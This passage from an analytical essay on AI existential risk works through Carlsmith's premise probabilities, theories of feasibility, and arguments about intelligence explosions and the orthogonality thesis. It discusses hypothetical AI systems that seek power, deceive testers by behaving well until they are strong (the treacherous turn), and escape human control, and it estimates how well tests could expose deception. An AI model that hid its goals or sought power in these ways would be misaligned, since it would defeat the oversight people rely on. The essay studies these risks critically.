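| Premise | Probability | Catastrophe if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 7.9% |
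| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
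| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx 0.05$$

or about 5 per cent. With the first premise certain, the product rises to about 8 per cent. The other five premises thus bring the risk down from 100 per cent to 8, and doubt about the first brings it down from 8 to 5.

Even this overstates what a proof of possibility would add. The first premise also depends on cost and timing, and Carlsmith based his 65 per cent mainly on a forecast of how fast AI would progress. He already thought that human abilities were far from any hard limit. A proof of impossibility would matter far more, because it would reduce the product of the premises' probabilities to zero.

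The first premise looks much more likely to be true now than it did in 2021. AI systems persuade people by text better than elite debaters do and find hundreds of security flaws, although it is less clear that they understand power well enough to meet the full definition. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Certainty about the first premise would have raised it to only 8 per cent, so he must also have become more worried about a later premise or about scenarios outside the argument.

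These figures are rough. With low and high guesses for each premise, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. The number of premises can also affect the result. Someone who never gives any premise more than 90 per cent will get at most 53 per cent from six premises and 28 per cent from twelve. Carlsmith regrouped his argument into three premises as a check and still got about 5 per cent, though he admits he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

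The recalculation also assumes that the first premise has no effect on the others. But if the systems arrive soon, people have less time to learn how to make them safe. Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40 per cent partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress.

### What it takes for something to be feasible

Political philosophers have studied feasibility closely because they often dismiss one another's proposals as infeasible. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* starts from the idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. It proposes two tests, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways*. The first is a yes-or-no test, which an outcome fails if a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature, prevents an agent from bringing it about. The second is a matter of degree, and ranks one outcome as more feasible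 than another if an agent who tries to bring it about is more likely to succeed, given soft constraints such as the economy, institutions and culture.

Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, turns the two ideas into formulas:

$$\text{BF}(O)\iff\exists A\;\,P(O\mid A)>0\qquad\qquad \text{SF}(O)=P(O\mid A_{\max})$$

Here O is an outcome and A is an action some agent could take. O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense (BF) if at least one such action has any chance of producing it. Its degree of feasibility (SF) is its probability given $A_{\max}$, the action that makes O most likely.

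The yes-or-no test is very easy to pass. Suppose a superintelligent program a billion bits long exists. Someone who chose each bit by tossing a coin would have a 1 in 2^1,000,000,000 chance of writing it. That is more than zero, so superintelligence would count as feasible. Lawford-Smith accepts that the test rules out little and thinks degrees of feasibility are more useful. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood raises a similar problem for accounts based on possibility alone. He could win ten lotteries in one day, but only by a fluke, and something that could happen only by a fluke isn't feasible.

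How feasible superintelligence is depends on who tries to build it, with what resources and by when. A researcher with a laptop and a year has almost no chance, while a rich country with 50 years has a much better one. Agents can also gain abilities they lack today, as when someone who speaks no Portuguese learns it by taking a class. Hamlin's example is space flight, which physics allowed but which was infeasible given what people knew in the early twentieth century.

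Feasibility also differs from likelihood. Southwood is virtually certain not to do a chicken dance in front of his boss, but he easily could. Suppose a company has a 50 per cent chance of trying to build a superintelligence, and a 90 per cent chance of succeeding if it tries. The chance that it builds one is then 45 per cent. A ban that halved the chance of trying would cut this to 22.5 per cent, but superintelligence would be just as feasible as before.

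Southwood also distinguishes infeasible options from very costly ones. People sometimes have good reason to choose a very costly option because the alternatives are even worse. If a superintelligence cost a trillion dollars, most companies could not afford one, but a large country that feared a rival might pay.

Feasibility also matters to the risk argument when people try to stop building superintelligence. Southwood points out that a group may be unable to act together even if every member could do its part. Ten companies could each give up work on superintelligence tomorrow, yet a joint halt could be infeasible because none will stop before the others. Carlsmith is pessimistic about international coordination, but he notes that people have held back from using technologies before. Several countries cut their use of nuclear power after accidents, and people have avoided human cloning largely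 for ethical reasons.

### People who agree that it is possible

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined what divides optimists and pessimists about AI. They used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what would cause what, and rarely about current facts.

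For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun is an optimist and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is a pessimist. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast machines will gain new abilities and whether people could recover from a failure. Guests on one podcast may not be typical of experts, and the study didn't measure disagreement about possibility separately. Still, its result fits Carlsmith's table, in which most of the doubt is about what will happen once people can build the systems.

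The philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts that true AI is logically possible but dismisses the danger. In *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2016), he called true AI "utterly implausible" because nobody has any idea how to begin engineering it, partly because we understand so little about our own brains and intelligence. AIXI's definition doesn't answer this objection, since Floridi already grants logical possibility. Today's AI systems are a better answer, because their developers built them without first understanding the brain. Floridi has since described such systems as agency without intelligence. But a system that outplans people could do the damage described in Carlsmith's fourth premise whether or not it counts as intelligent.

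In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts the next step, in which self-improving machines quickly become many times more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts such extraordinary growth needs strong positive reasons, and that it isn't enough for the growth to be physically possible or for our evidence not to rule it out.

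He adds four obstacles to that burden of proof:

- Good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.
- One slow part can hold back the rest. If nine tenths of a calculation became instantaneous, the whole would run only ten times as fast.
- Growth runs into physical limits, such as the heat that chips produce and the size of atoms.
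- Exponential increases in computing power have brought at best steady gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

Fast growth often slows down. A model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

These are good reasons to doubt an explosion, but they count much less against a slower route to superintelligence. Growth can level off and still end far above where it started. A population of 11 billion, for example, would be almost seven times that of 1900. Thorstad reports that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips still improved at the same rate, because companies spent far more on research.

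Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth, as in Bostrom's model, is a strong assumption. But they estimate that better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms together increase the effective computing power for AI about tenfold a year. Three more years at that rate would bring a thousandfold increase without an intelligence explosion, although it is uncertain how much more capable this would make AI. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion either.

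The case Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, depends mainly on what would follow if someone built a superintelligence with anything like current methods. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well in training, rather than by writing goals into it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this process would give a superintelligence goals nobody had chosen, and that almost any such goals would lead it to take resources that people need to live. They argue that people would lose the conflict and get no second attempt, so they call for an international halt to development.

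Two people can agree about whether superintelligence is possible and still disagree widely about this conclusion. Carlsmith's last four probabilities multiply to about 10 per cent. A reader convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares might give each of those premises 95 per cent, for a product of about 81 per cent. Part of the gap comes from considering different systems, since Yudkowsky and Soares write about full superintelligence. The rest comes from different views about how training shapes goals and whether people could recover from mistakes.

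### What it costs to argue from "it might be"

The philosopher John Danaher warns about appeals to mere epistemic possibility in *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). He criticizes appeals to what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because it expects people to shut it down otherwise, and pursues its real goals once it is strong. Good behavior in tests doesn't rule this out.

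Danaher compares the pessimists' argument about AI with sceptical theism, which defends belief in God by saying that God may allow suffering for reasons people can't grasp. Critics reply that anyone who takes this seriously can no longer judge whether any event is bad overall. Similarly, if good behaviour is never evidence of safety, no test can reassure anyone about a sufficiently capable AI. Danaher thinks this could be a sign that the pessimists' argument has gone wrong, or an extra reason to join them and stop building such systems. He concludes that people in this debate need to settle what kind of possibility an argument has to establish.

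An argument that a system could be hiding its goals also needs an estimate of how likely tests are to expose it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is deceptive, and that each test would expose a deceptive system one time in ten, while an honest system always passes. After 30 independent tests without a failure, the chance of deception falls to about 1 per cent. But if the tests could never expose a deceptive system, the chance stays at 20 per cent however many tests the system passes.

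A pessimist therefore has to explain why a system would hide its goals and why it would do so without mistakes. On the first question, Carlsmith noted that a system would deceive people in this way only if it cared about the future enough to want to be in use, and had enough to gain from it. He wasn't sure how often this would happen, particularly if developers were watching for it.

### The goals that agents can have

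Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, whatever its level of intelligence. Armstrong defends a restricted version: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". He excludes goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He also excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less effective, because an agent with that goal would not stay intelligent for long.

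Armstrong's super-designer supports the claim that such agents could exist. His argument about what people could build uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the results of actions. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal. The AI would query the oracle about each of its options and choose the one that best served its goal. Together, the two systems would be a superintelligence with that goal. Carlsmith adds the example of suicide chess, in which each player tries to lose. A program that gets better at this game doesn't start trying to win.

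The orthogonality thesis is a good reply to anyone who expects a superintelligence to be kind just because it is intelligent. But the possibility of agents with almost any goal is only weak evidence about which goals the agents we build will have. Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely to hold for agents people could build, but don't prove it. He also expects developers to aim at a narrow range of goals, so for them the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

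Counting possible goals doesn't help either. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 goals would be disastrous in a superintelligence. The chance that developers produce a disastrous one would be 99.9 per cent only if they chose at random, and they don't. Their methods could do much better than chance, or worse. To estimate the real chance, we have to look at those methods. Carlsmith does this for his third premise. He worries that developers search for systems that score well on measurable behavior, without directly controlling or understanding what the systems aim for.

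In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say the claim that machines will surpass people and escape their control assumes general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. The orthogonality thesis assumes only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. The conclusion doesn't follow if the word changes meaning between premises, and if its meaning stays the same, they argue, at least one premise is false.

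This objection is a serious one for arguments that rest on the single word "intelligence". Carlsmith largely avoids it by listing the abilities he means, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion. The remaining question is whether a system could be better than people at all of these without the kind of reflection that would improve its goals. AIXI's goal of maximizing reward stays fixed however well it plans, so such a system involves no contradiction, but this tells us little about whether real systems would be like that.

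People provide some evidence that reflection doesn't reliably improve goals. Armstrong lists distinguished scientists whose ethics ranged from humanitarian to evil, and someone can find no flaw in an argument for vegetarianism and still eat meat. Müller and Cannon would therefore need a reason to expect reflection to improve the goals of machines. They agree that AI with only instrumental intelligence could still do very serious damage if people design or use it badly.

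### What to plan for

The mere possibility of a disaster is not enough to justify preparing for it. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and would remove one hundredth of the risk of losing $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. If the risk is 5 per cent, the programme saves $50 billion on average and is well worth having. If the risk is one in a billion, the disaster is still possible, but the programme saves only $1,000 on average. Lawford-Smith makes the matching point about good outcomes. A good enough outcome can be worth pursuing even if the chance of success is low, as long as there is some chance.

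A safety programme might prevent a disaster, but it might also bring one closer. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) argues that the techniques that make chatbots behave well also make them more attractive to customers and investors, and so speed up the development of dangerous systems. To decide whether such work helps, we have to estimate the size of both effects.

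The opposite mistake is to infer that superintelligence poses no risk because it is impractical today. Such reasoning often rests on an error Southwood describes, in which people call a carbon-neutral economy infeasible when they have shown only that one without higher petrol prices is infeasible. Someone who dismisses superintelligence because no computer can run AIXI makes the same error, since there may be other ways to build it.

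Costs can also fall quickly, so a purely financial obstacle may not last long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If this continued, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

Other obstacles would outlast any such trend. AIXItl's computing time doubles with every extra bit of program length, so a fourfold annual improvement would add only two bits a year. At that rate, reaching programs of a million bits would take half a million years, and physical limits would end the trend long before then. Before we rely on an obstacle, we need to know whether such a trend could overcome it.

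Preparation takes time too. Suppose a safeguard takes ten years to develop. If governments start work on it only when superintelligence becomes affordable, the safeguard will be ready ten years too late.

### Hopes, and dangers that need no superintelligence

Possibility supports hopeful claims as well as fearful ones. If agents with almost any goal can exist, so can a superintelligence that wants what is good for people, but that doesn't mean anyone will build one in time. Hamlin points out that two actions can be feasible separately but not together. For example, a company might have time to finish a superintelligence before its rivals or to test one thoroughly, but not to do both.

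Some pessimists deny that lasting safety is possible. Yampolskiy, whose argument Koçak and colleagues analyse, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues partly that no method of checking software can reach complete certainty, especially when the software can rewrite itself. This is an argument against guaranteeing safety, but a superintelligence could be safe even though nobody could prove it.

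One safe superintelligence might not be enough, however. Nielsen expects the ideas behind it to spread to people who are less careful or have different views about what "safe" means. Even an obedient one could be dangerous as a tool, because it might find a simple recipe for a weapon that could end humanity. Nielsen also thinks the phrase "probability of doom" is misleading, because the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. A forecast like Carlsmith's 5 per cent includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent the catastrophe.

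Many risks from AI don't depend on superintelligence. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2021) discusses surveillance, manipulation and biased decisions, all of which existing systems can make worse. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require superintelligence either. A system that beat the best humans at hacking and military strategy, and could plan how to gain power, would meet his definition even if it was worse than humans at other tasks, such as writing novels. So even a proof that superintelligence is impossible would not rule out the catastrophe he describes.
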